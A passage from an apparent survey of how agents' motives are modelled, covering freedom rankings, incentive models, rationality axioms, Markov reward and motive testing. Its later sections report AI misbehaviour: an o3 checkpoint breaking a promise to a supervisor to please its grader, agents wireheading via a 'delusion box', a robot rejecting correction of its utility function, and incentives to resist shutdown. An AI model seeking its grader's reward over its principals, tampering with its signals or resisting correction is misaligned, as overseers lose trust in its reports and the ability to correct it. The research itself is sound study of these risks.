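2. A menu with two options offers more freedom than a menu with only one of them.
3. Adding the same new option to two menus doesn't change which of them offers more freedom.

They proved that the only ranking that satisfies all three axioms is by number of options. A ball alone and a block alone are equal by the first axiom. Adding a ring to each keeps them equal by the third, so the ball and ring offer as much freedom as the block and ring. Repeating such steps makes all menus of the same size equal, and the second axiom ranks larger menus higher. In a world without chance, empowerment ranks states the same way, by the number of outcomes the agent can reach.

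The third axiom is the least plausible. Adding a second red ball to a menu that already has one hardly increases anyone's freedom, while adding a red ball to a menu with only a block does. Counting options gives both additions the same value. To avoid this, a builder has to specify how different the options are, or how much they matter, and the measure then depends on the builder's judgement.

In a 2014 experiment, Bartling, Fehr and Herz tried to measure what people will pay to make a decision themselves. Participants could keep control of a decision or delegate it to somebody else, and the researchers found the terms on which each participant was just willing to delegate. On those terms, keeping control and delegating amounted to two gambles that the participant treated as equally good. The researchers later asked participants to price the same two gambles without any decision right attached.

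Most participants put a higher price on the gamble that came from delegating, so they had been giving up money to keep control. Kreps's model cannot explain this, because control brought them no better outcomes. The experiment is good evidence that people value decision rights beyond their results, but it doesn't show why. Participants may have enjoyed deciding, or disliked depending on someone else.

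### One agent with two selves

*Autonomy and Motivation* (Ishida, 2011) offers another explanation of why pay can backfire. The agent in its model has two selves. Cognition plans what to do, and Affect decides how hard to work at it. Affect cannot remember why Cognition chose the plan, so it has to infer how rewarding the plan is. Cognition also cares more than Affect about pay that arrives later.

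Each plan has an intrinsic value v and an extrinsic value y, and v + y cannot exceed r, which Ishida calls the degree of autonomy. A larger r gives the agent more plans to choose from. Someone other than the agent sets the pay rate w, which multiplies y.

Suppose Cognition chooses the plan that maximises √v + √(wy). Affect cares less about pay, and puts in an effort of √v + 0.2√(wy). With r = 1, the results are:

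| Pay rate | Intrinsic value of the plan | Effort |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 3 | 0.25 | 0.80 |
| 8 | 0.11 | 0.87 |
| 15 | 0.06 | 1.00 |
| 24 | 0.04 | 1.16 |

A little pay leads Cognition to choose a duller plan but is too small to make up for the dullness to Affect, so effort falls. It returns to its original level only when the pay rate reaches 15. This agrees with experiments by Gneezy and Rustichini in which small payments were worse than none. Ishida also shows that pay is more likely to backfire in complex tasks, where Cognition does more of the planning, and that it never backfires when the two selves want the same things.

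If r rises from 1 to 4, effort doubles at every pay rate. Affect works harder only because it expects a better plan from a wider choice. It would work just as hard if it knew that somebody else had assigned an equally good plan. Ishida presents this as a model of autonomy increasing motivation, but it represents the usefulness of choosing, not the sense of acting willingly that Ryan and Deci mean by autonomy.

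### Motives in games

When several agents interact, their motives can change which game they are in effect playing. Merrick and Shafi model this by giving each agent a preferred level of payoff, I*. The agent values a payoff by how close it comes to that level:

perceived value = largest payoff − |payoff − I*|

In the prisoner's dilemma, each of two players can cooperate or defect. Suppose a player gets 4 for defecting while the other cooperates, 3 if both cooperate, 2 if both defect, and 1 for cooperating while the other defects. Defecting always pays more, whatever the other player does. The picture changes when the players have different values of I*:

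| Motive | I* | Defect against a cooperator | Both cooperate | Both defect | Cooperate against a defector |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Power | 4 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Achievement | 3.2 | 3.2 | 3.8 | 2.8 | 1.8 |
| Affiliation | 1.2 | 1.2 | 2.2 | 3.2 | 3.8 |

The power-motivated player faces the original game and should defect. The achievement-motivated player does best to copy the other player, and the affiliation-motivated player should always cooperate. In simulations with a hundred pairs of learning agents, the power-motivated pairs all moved towards defection and the affiliation-motivated pairs towards cooperation. The achievement-motivated pairs went either way, depending on how they started.

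Some evidence suggests that people with different motives play differently. In 1968, Terhune reported on pairs who had both cooperated on their first turn. Those with strong achievement motives both cooperated on 46.8% of later turns, compared with 9.4% for those with strong power motives.

But "affiliation" is a strange name for this parameter. The player cooperates because it prefers a payoff close to 1.2, not because it likes the other player or wants company. It would rather be exploited than share a reward of 3, though someone who saw only its choices might well call it friendly.

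### Authority and continuity as pay

In *Incentive-Responsive Agents*, a framework published in November, Su (2026) applies the idea of an employment contract to language-model agents that keep their memories and accounts for weeks. Su borrows authority, mastery and continuity from organisational psychology as possible incentives. An agent might begin with permission only to read files, then earn the right to send messages or run code. At the highest level it can spend money if a person approves each payment. Continuity means that the agent's memory and record survive, so good work today can bring it more resources later.

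Su writes the agent's utility for each task as

u = b + wŷ − ½ce² + ψA + δV

where b is a basic budget, w is a bonus and ŷ is 1 if the agent reports success. The third term is the cost of effort e. A measures how well the task fits the agent's continuing role, and V is the value of its future. The weights ψ and δ set how much role and future count. Mastery has no term of its own. Su explicitly says that ψ and δ are not feelings, and makes no claim that an agent wants to keep its job.

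In a simulation, cutting the agent's authority to its second-lowest level reduced the value produced per unit of cost by about 75%, partly because the agent was no longer allowed to do some of its tasks. Raising the intrinsic weight ψ from 0.30 to 0.45 increased this ratio by only 1.1%, which Su could not distinguish from no effect. These results reflect how Su programmed the simulator to respond to each weight.

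Su also tested real language models on 60 tasks, such as scheduling meetings and finding facts in documents. Adding a message that "your bonus and continued employment depend on demonstrating success" changed the success rate from 90% to 87%, a difference that could easily be chance. The test had little room to show an improvement, because the model already succeeded every time at three of the four kinds of task.

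Changing the resources worked better. Su sent the more valuable tasks to a stronger model with a larger reasoning budget and allowed one retry after a failure on any task. The success rate rose to 100%. This is not evidence that an agent responds to incentives, because for three-quarters of the tasks Su replaced the model instead of giving the same one an incentive.

Su also warns that under such a contract, an agent that benefits from continuing to exist has a reason to resist being shut down. The framework therefore keeps resets easy to carry out and gives the agent no say in them.

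### What choices cannot show

All these models measure how much an agent will give up for self-direction, but they don't show what the agent values about it. The weight w sets how much pay an agent will give up for interest, and the experiment by Bartling and colleagues estimates how much people will give up for control.

Agents can make the same choice for different reasons. Suppose three agents all choose the option B described at the start of this section, giving up 0.6 in pay. The first acts out of interest, with a weight of 1 on intrinsic reward. The second acts out of habit, because it adds 0.7 to the option it chose last time and has always chosen B. The third acts out of obedience to an instruction that adds 0.7 to B.

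More choices would help tell these agents apart. If B became as dull as A, the first agent would switch to A and the others would stay with B. If someone then made the other two choose A once, the second would stick with A and the third would return to B. But if someone instructed the third agent to prefer B only while B is interesting, it could match the first agent in every situation. A utility function records what an agent prefers, and the same preferences can have different sources.

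Engineers face a similar problem when they try to infer a reward function from examples of expert behaviour. *Reward Models in Deep Reinforcement Learning* calls the problem "inherently ill-posed" because several reward functions can explain the same behaviour. Engineers usually add a rule for choosing among them, such as preferring the one that assumes least about what the examples leave open. This gives them a usable reward function, but it doesn't establish that the expert was pursuing it.

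An economist could reply that if a weight of 1 correctly predicts what an agent will do at every rate of pay, it makes no difference to the prediction whether the weight represents interest or an instruction. Su takes much the same position, and invites sceptics to read all the results as statements about a control system. This is a good answer for someone who only has to set an agent's pay or permissions.

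It works less well when conditions change. Bénabou and Tirole don't simply assume that people react badly to rewards, because only an explanation of the reaction can predict when it will occur. Likewise, deleting the instruction would immediately change the third agent's choice but not the first agent's, and nobody could predict this from the three agents' earlier choices of B.

The economist can add the instruction to the list of conditions so that the model can still be used for prediction, but this requires information about how the agent works inside. Finding out whether the agent is interested in B requires the same kind of information.

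## Check the motives against the demands of rationality

A builder cannot always tell from an agent's choices why it makes them, but can check whether its motives make sense together. Philosophers, economists and computer scientists have argued for at least five requirements that a rational account of motivation should meet:

1. The agent's preferences fit together, so that it does not work against itself.
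2. The agent sticks to its plans unless it learns something new.
3. The agent cares about what happens in the world, and not only about the signal that reports it.
4. The agent has a defensible way to decide whether to keep or change its ends.
5. The agent prefers one thing to another for reasons, which the account can state.

Researchers have proved exact theorems about coherence and planning. They have made much less progress on how an agent should acquire a new end.

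### Coherent preferences

The usual standard of coherence is the four axioms that the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern set out in the 1940s. The axioms concern lotteries, which are sets of outcomes with a probability for each. If A and C are lotteries, pA + (1 − p)C is a gamble that gives A with probability p and C otherwise.

| Axiom | What it requires | The argument for it |
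|---|---|---|
| Completeness | The agent prefers A to B, prefers B to A, or is indifferent | The agent has to choose something |
| Transitivity | If A is at least as good as B, and B as C, then A is at least as good as C | An agent that preferred a ball to a block, a block to a ring and a ring to a ball would pay for each swap and end up where it started |
| Independence | A is at least as good as B exactly when pA + (1 − p)C is at least as good as pB + (1 − p)C, for any p strictly between 0 and 1 | C is equally likely in both gambles, so it gives no reason to prefer either |
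| Continuity | If A is at least as good as B, and B as C, then some p makes B exactly as good as pA + (1 − p)C | No outcome is so good or so bad that the slightest chance of it outweighs everything else |

Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that an agent's preferences satisfy all four axioms exactly when a utility function represents them, meaning that the agent always prefers the lottery with the higher expected utility. Individual utilities have no meaning on their own, because doubling them all or adding 7 to each leaves the preferences unchanged.

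In reinforcement learning, an agent receives reward one step at a time. Richard Sutton's reward hypothesis (2004) holds that all goals and purposes amount to maximising the expected total of a single reward signal. Silver and colleagues claimed in *Reward is Enough* (2021) that maximising reward could account for intelligence and all its associated abilities. Someone could accept Sutton's hypothesis about goals and still doubt that reward explains intelligence.

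Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, worked out when Sutton's hypothesis is true. They treat a goal as a preference between histories, which are records of what the agent observes and does. They assume that an agent prefers one policy to another if, from some time onwards, it always prefers the histories the first policy produces. If these preferences satisfy the four axioms, every history has a utility, and the reward for a step can be the change in utility it brings. But this reward may depend on the agent's entire past.

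A Markov reward depends only on the current state and action. To guarantee one, Bowling and colleagues add a fifth axiom, temporal γ-indifference. Let t·A stand for a step t followed by the future A. The agent must be indifferent between two gambles. One gives t·A with probability 1/(1 + γ(t)) and otherwise B, and the other gives t·B with that probability and otherwise A. In terms of utility, this means

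u(t·A) − u(t·B) = γ(t) × [u(A) − u(B)]

where γ(t) is between 0 and 1. Putting the same step in front of two futures may shrink the difference between them, but it cannot reverse their order. If A is worth 10, B is worth 4 and γ(t) is 0.9, the difference shrinks from 6 to 5.4.

Bowling and colleagues prove that preferences satisfy all five axioms exactly when there is a Markov reward r such that

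u(t·h) = r(t) + γ(t)u(h)

for every step t and history h. This is the usual discounted sum of rewards, except that the discount factor may differ from step to step.

### A task that no Markov reward captures

Suppose a robot alternates between two rooms, each with a red button and a green one. On every visit it presses one button, then moves to the other room regardless of which it pressed. Its task is to take the same action in both rooms, so it should always press red or always press green.

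Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021), in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, prove that no Markov reward makes exactly these two policies optimal. (Their own example requires a different action in each room, which becomes this task if someone swaps the labels in one room.) Let r₁ and r₂ be the rewards for pressing a button in each room. A robot that starts in room 1, and always presses a there and b in room 2, can expect a total of

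V(a, b) = [r₁(a) + γr₂(b)] / (1 − γ²)

Each total is the sum of a part that depends only on room 1 and a part that depends only on room 2. Therefore

V(red, red) + V(green, green) = V(red, green) + V(green, red)

If the two matching policies both have the highest possible value v, the left side equals 2v, and so does the right. Neither of the mismatched policies on the right can have a value above v, so each must have a value of exactly v and is therefore optimal too.

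*On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (2024) gives a more general reason. Under a Markov reward, each state has its own set of best actions, and any policy that always picks from those sets is optimal. This also means that no Markov reward can have, as its only optimal policy, playing rock, paper and scissors with equal probability.

Bowling and colleagues trace the failure to their fifth axiom. After pressing red, the robot prefers to press red next, but after pressing green it prefers green, so the first press reverses its preference between the same two futures. Abel and colleagues give another counterexample, a task that specifies what the agent should do in a state it never reaches. Bowling and colleagues do not count this as a goal, since policies that differ only in that state produce identical histories.

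The robot with the buttons needs to remember only the last colour it pressed. If its state includes that colour, a reward of 1 for a match is Markov and captures the task. But the builder has to notice that the robot needs this memory. Abel and colleagues provide efficient algorithms that either find a suitable reward function or report that none exists. They tried random tasks in small simulated worlds, and under almost all conditions at least some tasks had no suitable reward. They also show that a task may have a suitable reward in each of several environments but no single reward that works in all of them.

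A single fixed policy is easy to reward. *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making* (2022) points out that a builder can give the agent +1 whenever it follows the policy and −1 otherwise. By this method, a robot that walks in circles would count as having the goal of walking in circles. The reward only restates the behaviour, so finding a reward function that an agent maximises doesn't show that the agent has a purpose.

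### Where the axioms may ask too much

Some motives that seem reasonable break the axioms. In *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning*, Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan (2024) question completeness. They doubt that a walk on the beach and eating breakfast have a common measure, and recommend staying open to other ways of describing goals. A robot always does something, but this doesn't show that its program ranks the options, because it may be unable to compare them. That is different from being indifferent. A tiny bonus for studying birds should settle the matter for a robot that is indifferent between studying birds and studying ships, but it may make no difference to a robot that cannot compare them.

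Motives with constraints can violate independence. Suppose a robot wants to learn as much as possible without losing battery charge on average. Option C is to rest on the charger, where the robot gains 1 unit of charge and learns nothing.

| Option | Learning | Average change in charge | Within the limit? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 | Yes |
| B | 3 | −1 | No |
| A or C, equally likely | 0.5 | +0.5 | Yes |
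| B or C, equally likely | 1.5 | 0 | Yes |

The robot prefers A to B, but it prefers a gamble between B and C to a gamble between A and C with the same chance of C. Bowling and colleagues use a similar example to show that the reward hypothesis does not cover goals of this kind.

*Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light* (2025) argues that biological drives break independence too. Because hunger and thirst have lethal limits, an animal has to satisfy a minimum for each instead of maximising a total. The conclusion does not seem to follow from lethal limits alone. A limit on an average breaks independence, as the table shows, but a limit on what actually happens need not. An animal that maximises its chance of keeping every quantity within its limits can satisfy all four axioms.

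Like the matching buttons, caution can require memory. Bowling and colleagues describe an agent that first receives 0 or 1 at random and then chooses between 0 and 1. If it dislikes variation enough, it should choose whichever number it did not receive, so that the total is always 1. No Markov reward produces this behavior unless the state records what the agent received.

*Beyond Scalar Rewards* (Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman, 2025) examines motives that violate the continuity axiom. Suppose a robot must not risk injuring anyone, however much it might learn. If an experiment is worth 100 and has a one in a million chance of causing an injury, a penalty of just over 100 million will deter the robot. That penalty is too small if the chance is one in a billion, and no finite penalty is large enough for every risk. An agent that treats one outcome as infinitely bad therefore needs two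 rewards. It compares its options by safety first, and considers learning only when they are equally safe. Exact ties in risk are probably rare outside simple simulations, so a robot with these priorities might hardly ever explore.

An agent that values its own ability to choose also seems to break independence. Suppose a robot values two toys at 4 each. If somebody tosses a coin to decide which one it gets, independence makes the gamble worth 4. But if the robot is rewarded for entropy, as under the maximum occupancy principle, it would value making the random pick itself at 4 plus some weight times 1 bit.

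*Rationalizing Boltzmann Rationality* (Pitis, 2026) removes the conflict by applying independence only to chance events in the environment. Separate axioms govern the agent's own choices. For example, the relative probability of choosing two actions must not depend on which other actions are available. Together the axioms lead to exactly the entropy bonus, but they do not fix its weight. According to Pitis, whether an agent values its own ability to choose is a design decision.

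The axioms for choice work badly when options are near-duplicates. Suppose an agent that follows them has eleven equally good answers to choose from, ten of which are paraphrases of each other. It will pick one of those ten about 91% of the time. Pattanaik and Xu's ranking of menus by number of options has the same fault.

In *The syntax and semantics of goals*, Abel and Ho (2026) compare reward to a language. A reward of 7 means nothing until something connects it to a preference between policies. They list several languages that can express more than Markov rewards, including logical formulas about the order of events and small programs that compute a reward. They leave open which axioms goals in general should satisfy.

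On this view, two reward functions that rank all policies the same way have the same meaning, so the axioms cannot distinguish an agent that acts out of interest from one that acts out of obedience any better than the agents' choices can. The axioms also allow any goal, so an agent that wants only to watch television static can be coherent.

### Consistency over time

An agent may have coherent preferences at every moment and still undo its own plans. It is dynamically consistent if it will still want tomorrow what it wants today for tomorrow, unless it learns something in between. The argument for this requirement resembles the one for transitivity, because an inconsistent agent might pay today to commit itself to a plan and pay again tomorrow to escape it.

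Curiosity may look inconsistent because it fades. In the room with three screens, the alternating screen stopped rewarding the agent once it had learned the pattern. A Markov reward can't fade this way if the state is only the screen in front of the agent. If the state also includes what the agent knows, the same state always brings the same reward. The agent can then foresee that it will get bored and plan to move on. Without that information, it expects the screen to stay interesting and makes plans that it later abandons.

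Pitis (2023) notes in *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards* that many popular exploration methods implicitly use non-Markovian rewards. The obvious remedy is to add the agent's knowledge to the state, but this can make the state space far too large to plan with. Even if the agent only records between zero and nine visits to each of 20 places, there are 10²⁰ possible records.

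An agent sometimes changes its mind without learning anything. Suppose one motive gives a reward of 10 at time t, discounted by a factor of 0.5 per step, and another gives a reward of 6 one step later, discounted by a factor of 0.9 per step.

| Steps before time t | Present value of the 10 | Present value of the 6 | Preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.25 | 3.94 | Wait for the 6 |
| 2 | 2.50 | 4.37 | Wait for the 6 |
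| 1 | 5.00 | 4.86 | Take the 10 |
| 0 | 10.00 | 5.40 | Take the 10 |

Three steps ahead, the agent plans to wait, but when the time comes it takes the 10. If both motives had the same discount factor, their values would shrink at the same rate and the preference would never reverse.

Pitis shows how much damage this can do, using the example of an agent that can either work or play at each step. Play is worth 0.5 with a discount factor of 0.5, while work is worth 0.3 with a discount factor of 0.9.

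| Plan | Total value |
|---|---|
| Always play | 1.00 |
| Always work | 3.00 |
| Play once, then always work | 3.20 |
| Play twice, then always work | 3.18 |

The best plan is to play today and work from tomorrow. Tomorrow the agent makes the same calculation and plays again, so it ends up always playing, which is the worst plan of the four.

Pitis proves that no Markov reward can combine motives with different discount factors and satisfy some appealing conditions. The separate motives and the combination must obey the four axioms and be dynamically consistent, and the combination must rank two options equally whenever every motive does. An earlier theorem by the economist John Harsanyi shows that the combined value must then be a weighted sum of the separate values, with the same weights everywhere. One step into the future, a motive with weight w and discount factor γᵢ has weight wγᵢ.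 If the combination has a single discount factor γ, the same motive must have weight wγ. So all motives with nonzero weight must have the same discount factor.

Pitis solves this problem by letting the weights change. After each step, the agent multiplies each motive's weight by that motive's own discount factor, which adds one number per motive to its state. After one step of play, the weights are 0.5 for play and 0.9 for work. Working from then on is worth 0.9 × 3 = 2.70, while playing once more and then working is worth 0.25 + 2.43 = 2.68, so the agent starts work as planned.

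This makes the agent consistent by tying it to its initial preferences. Play and work start with equal weights, but after ten steps the weight of play is about 0.001 and that of work about 0.35. Pitis argues against giving the initial preferences this much control, and suggests blending in the agent's current preferences at each step, which makes the agent slightly less consistent.

These problems can arise in ordinary curious agents. Burda and colleagues trained agents with random network distillation, using a discount factor of 0.999 per step for game points and 0.99 for novelty. The simplest remedy is to use one discount factor for all rewards, but the builder then needs a reason to discount intrinsic and extrinsic rewards at the same rate.

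### The delusion box

A consistent agent may still care only about its own signals. In *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (2011), Ring and Orseau considered what four kinds of agent would do with a "delusion box", an imagined device that lets an agent alter its observations before receiving them.

| What the agent seeks | What the box can show it | Does it use the box? |
|---|---|---|
| Reward | The highest reward, at every step | Yes |
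| A goal | Signs that it has achieved the goal | Yes |
| Correct predictions | Observations that are easy to predict | Yes |
| Knowledge | Observations that its own program produces | Not consistently |

The argument about reward is the simplest. If the highest reward is 1, the box gives 1 at every step, while the outside world gives less on average. *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) points out that Ring and Orseau's arguments, though written formally, are not complete proofs.

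Their knowledge-seeking agent prefers histories that it considered improbable. It can predict what its own program will display, so it has little reason to use the box. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) explains that this result holds only if the agent cannot predict the outside world and the box cannot produce every observation at random with equal probability. A box that produced truly random static could therefore attract this agent, much as the noisy television attracted agents rewarded for prediction error.

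An agent rewarded for information gain has a better defence, because static from the box teaches it nothing about the world. But an agent rewarded whenever its predictions improve could cheat by wiping its memory and relearning the same pattern.

An empowerment motive does not stop a robot from manipulating its own observations, because a box that lets the robot choose which picture it sees raises its empowerment even if nothing outside the box changes.

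*Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning* (2016) states the problem formally. A person with utility function u gives the state s an inner reward u(s), but the agent observes only

r = d(u(s))

where d is whatever the agent has done to its reward signal. If the agent rewires its sensor to report 1 all the time, r is 1 whatever happens in the world. An agent that maximises r has a reason to do this. The paper proposes that the agent should instead treat the reward as evidence about u, with a restriction on its actions that removes the incentive to corrupt that evidence.

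*Model-based Utility Functions* instead has the agent first infer a model of its environment and then calculate utility from it. A robot that wants a ball in the corner would reject the box, because its model predicts that only the picture will change. This seems the right kind of motive, but the builder has to identify the ball within a model that the robot has learned. Oudeyer and Kaplan's criterion makes such a motive harder to combine with intrinsic motivation, because it requires a reward that does not depend on what the information is about.

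### Why an agent would keep its ends

An agent that can rewrite its own program could change its utility function instead of its observations. *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt et al., 2016) compares three ways an agent could evaluate such a change. For example, a robot that values each discovery at 1 and expects to make 50 could switch to a utility function that gives it 100 for standing still.

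| How the robot judges the future | Stay curious | Switch | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| By the utility function it will have then | 50 | 100 | Switches |
| By its present one, without foreseeing that its behaviour will change | 50 | 50 | Has no reason to refuse |
| By its present one, foreseeing the change in behaviour | 50 | 0 | Stays curious |

The robot in the last row keeps its curiosity because it expects to make fewer discoveries without it. It would avoid a locked cupboard for the same reason, and it needs no separate desire to stay as it is. Sripada argues that learning cannot revise an agent's reward function, but this robot could revise its utility function and has no reason to.

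The result assumes that the world responds only to the agent's actions, not to its program. If an owner offered a laboratory only to robots that agreed to become slightly less curious, a curious robot might accept because the laboratory would let it make more discoveries overall.

An artificial agent could judge changes to its motives by its present utility. This rule protects a good motive from tampering, but it protects a bad one equally well. A robot that values static because its builder made a mistake would reject the correction, and no robot following the rule would adopt a new end on the grounds that it was worth having.

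### Reasons, commitment and new values

The economist Amartya Sen, in *Rational Fools* (1977), objected to describing a person by a single preference ordering. Srinivasa and Deshmukh (2022), in *AI and the Sense of Self*, repeat Sen's joke about a stranger who asks someone the way to the railway station. That person points to the post office instead and asks the stranger to post a letter on the way. The stranger agrees, intending to open the letter and look for valuables. People who pursued only their own interests would often behave like this.

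Sen distinguishes sympathy from commitment. Someone who helps because another person's pain upsets them acts from sympathy, and feels better when the pain stops. Someone who acts from commitment chooses an action they expect to leave them worse off than an available alternative.

Srinivasa and Deshmukh propose a formula for an agent that identifies with another:

u = (own payoff + γ × other's payoff) / (1 + γ)

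where γ here measures how closely it identifies with the other agent. They apply this to a prisoner's dilemma in which mutual cooperation pays each player 6, mutual defection pays 1, and defecting against a cooperator pays 10. Suppose the exploited player gets 0. With γ = 0.8, cooperating with a cooperator is worth 6 and defecting is worth only 5.6. Against a defector, cooperating is worth 4.4 and defecting is worth 1. The agent therefore cooperates either way.

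An artificial agent could easily follow this rule, but the rule represents sympathy rather than commitment. The agent cooperates because the other player's payoff counts as partly its own, so it still does what is best by its own utility function. Sen suggested representing commitment by ranking whole preference orderings, so that a person could act on an ordering they considered more moral than the one that described their own interests. An artificial agent could have several reward functions and follow a rule based on their ranking, but someone would have to supply that ranking.

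Dietrich and List, in *Where Do Preferences Come From?* (2013), derive preferences from reasons. Each option has properties, and some of those properties motivate the agent at a given time. The agent prefers x to y when

P(x) ∩ M ranks above P(y) ∩ M

where P(x) is the set of x's properties, M is the set of properties that motivate the agent, and ∩ picks out the properties in both sets. A fixed "weighing relation" ranks the resulting combinations.

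Suppose a ball is new and noisy, while a block is neither. The weighing relation ranks being new above having no motivating properties, and ranks having none above being both new and noisy. If only novelty motivates the robot, it chooses the ball. If noise begins to matter too, perhaps because a child is asleep nearby, the robot's preference changes and it chooses the block, although it still weighs reasons in the same way.

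Dietrich and List prove that, under a technical condition, preferences have this form if they meet two requirements. The agent must be indifferent between options with the same motivating properties. When a new property starts to motivate the agent, its preferences between options that lack that property must stay the same.

This rule is more useful to a builder than a bare utility function. It can distinguish an agent that chooses an option because the option is interesting from one that chooses it because of an instruction, since it lists a different property for each. It also allows an agent's preferences to change without rewriting everything the agent values. But it doesn't determine which properties ought to motivate an agent or when M should change, so the builder has to specify both.

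Richard Pettigrew's *Choosing for Changing Selves* (2019) argues that a person whose values may change should combine the utilities of their past, present and future selves, giving each a weight. Suppose the curious robot gives its present self a weight of w and its future self a weight of 1 − w, where w ranges from 0 (only the future self counts) to 1 (only the present self counts). Staying curious is worth 50 to both selves, so its combined value is 50. Standing still is worth 0 to the present self and 100 to the future self, so switching has a combined value of 100(1 − w). The robot should switch if w is below 0.5.

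This rule is exact, but it suits people better than machines. People have limited influence over how strongly they will value something later. A robot that can edit its utility function could replace a utility of 100 with one of a million, and then almost any weight on its future self would favour the change. Capping utilities would help, but the robot could still choose whichever goal was easiest to satisfy.

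Agnes Callard's *Aspiration* (2018) describes people who try to acquire a value they do not yet have. A student who takes a class to learn to love music cannot fully appreciate what a music lover values in it, and she knows her present reasons fall short. She is doing more than satisfying her existing preferences, but she isn't picking a future self at random.

A program could imitate part of this by treating its utility function as uncertain and its experience as evidence about what is worth wanting. But it would need a list of the values it might discover and a rule for what counts as evidence for each. The music student has no such list, and Callard's account doesn't provide one. Callard makes a good case that acquiring a new value can be rational, but a builder would have to decide which changes count as improvements before turning the account into a program.

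## Test whether the agent acts from the motive attributed to it

An agent rewarded for learning during training may not pursue learning once trained. Training favours only behaviour that earned reward at the time, and several different aims can produce the same behaviour. Builders often call such an agent curious, which assumes that it pursues what they rewarded.

*Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) cites the example of an agent that was rewarded for collecting a coin, which always lay at the right-hand end of a game level. The agent learned to run to the right instead of seeking the coin. Intrinsic rewards can go wrong in the same way. Suppose a robot is rewarded for learning progress in Schmidhuber's imagined room, where red boxes hold new patterns and blue boxes hold noise. It may learn to seek new patterns, or it may learn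 to open red boxes. Both aims earn the same reward as long as the patterns are in the red boxes.

### What reward does in training

In *Reward is not the optimization target*, Turner (2022) argues that trained agents will not, in general, aim mainly at reward. The argument concerns policy-gradient methods, which adjust a policy directly so that actions leading to reward become more likely. Turner calls an agent a "reward optimizer" if it reliably prefers reward without doing the task to doing the task without reward.

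Suppose a person trains a robot by pressing a button whenever it puts rubbish in a bin. Each press strengthens the processes in the robot's network that led to it, such as recognising rubbish and grasping it. Thoughts about the button played no part, so training has not strengthened them. If the robot later works out what the button does, it has no particular reason to press it. It even has a reason not to, because pressing the button would gradually train it to care about the button instead of putting rubbish in the bin.

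One objection is that training selects for agents that get a lot of reward. Turner replies that training selects just as strongly for whatever goes along with reward. If the goal in a maze is the only red object, training an agent to get reward also trains it to reach red objects. Evolution selected animals for reproductive success, but they do not aim at it above all else.

This is a good argument that reward need not become the agent's aim, but a weaker one that it won't. It fits less well for a robot that stores estimates of future reward and takes the action with the highest one, because predicted reward guides every step. A policy-gradient method can also produce a network that plans internally, and that network might plan for reward. Turner concedes that training on varied tasks may favour thinking about reward, since reward is what solving mazes and writing sonnets have in common.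 Turner also leaves open what happens when a language model has learned from text first.

In slides from 2026, de Font Reaulx points out that theorists expect reward both to provide simple signals that update the agent and to be what the agent tries to achieve. An intrinsic reward can provide those signals without being what the agent tries to achieve.

### A model that sides with its grader

Today's language models learn from text and then get reinforcement learning on many kinds of task, which is the case that Turner left open. In the full paper on their experiments, *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), Højmark and colleagues tested versions of OpenAI's o3 from four stages of one training run that included no safety training. They wanted to know whether the model did what users and developers wanted or what its grader, the program that scores its answers, would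 reward. Ordinary behaviour cannot show this, because the two usually coincide. They therefore changed what the model believed:

1. They generated articles, memos and other documents in which the grader rewards one thing and another party wants the opposite. There were about 4,600 documents for each party.
2. They trained one copy of the model on these documents, and a second copy on documents with the two preferences swapped.
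3. They gave both copies the same tasks and compared their behaviour.

Changing only the model's belief about its grader would leave the result ambiguous. A model that learns its grader likes a certain coding style may infer that users like it too, and adopt the style to please them.

In one test, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use an editing tool that it needed for a coding task. The table gives the share of about 300 runs in which it broke the promise.

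| Stage of training | Grader rewards finishing, leaders want honesty | Grader rewards honesty, leaders want the task finished | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The 9% figure is as informative as the 87%. The late model usually kept its promise when it believed that the grader rewarded honesty, even though, according to the documents, OpenAI's leaders wanted the task finished. This comes close to Turner's definition, because the model gave up the task to get the reward it expected.

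Højmark and colleagues found a similar trend with choices that have no right answer, such as single or double quotation marks in code. As training progressed, the model increasingly sided with the grader against users, developers and a fictional European law. Its behaviour changed comparatively little between stages when the documents set any two of those other parties against each other, so the model had not simply become more responsive to authority.

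They also checked the method on three models they had trained to please a known party. It identified the right party every time on short Python tasks, but on three other sets of tasks, the model trained to please users appeared to favor the grader slightly.

The evidence comes from a single training run and mostly from short coding tasks. Training on the documents may also have changed the model in other ways. The method doesn't distinguish a model that wants approval for its own sake from one that wants it to avoid being modified. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* argues that several motives close to reward-seeking are at least as plausible.

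These results count against Turner's expectation that reward would not become a main aim, at least for this model. They also support the warning against inferring an agent's motive from its reward, because two versions from the same run differed greatly in how much they depended on the grader.

### Five tests

Suppose the owner of the box-opening robot also gave it a point for every red box it opened during training, and it now opens red boxes all day. It may be seeking new patterns, seeking points, or acting out of habit. These explanations predict different reactions to a change that the robot knows about.

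| Change | Seeks new patterns | Seeks points | Has a habit |
|---|---|---|---|
| The points stop | Carries on | Stops | Carries on |
| The patterns move to the blue boxes | Switches to blue | Stays with red | Stays with red |
| It may choose a new pattern on a screen, a red box with a familiar pattern, or rest, all for no points | Chooses the screen | Has no reason to prefer any | Chooses the box |
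| A researcher edits its estimate of what each box will teach it | Changes its choice | Stays with red | Stays with red |

Removing the extrinsic reward shows whether the behaviour depends on that reward, but not whether the agent acts from curiosity or habit. Learned values also take time to fade. If the robot values opening a box at 8 and each unrewarded attempt halves that estimate, it will open four more boxes before it prefers an alternative worth 0.9. If the policy was frozen after training, it no longer receives reward, so removing the reward changes nothing unless the agent has beliefs about reward, as o3 did.

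A better way to detect habit is to change what the activity leads to. Mollenauer did this by feeding some trained rats before letting them run for food. The experimenter has to change one result at a time, since new patterns might also be brighter or louder than old ones. Even a robot that follows the patterns to the blue boxes may want the patterns only as a means to something else.

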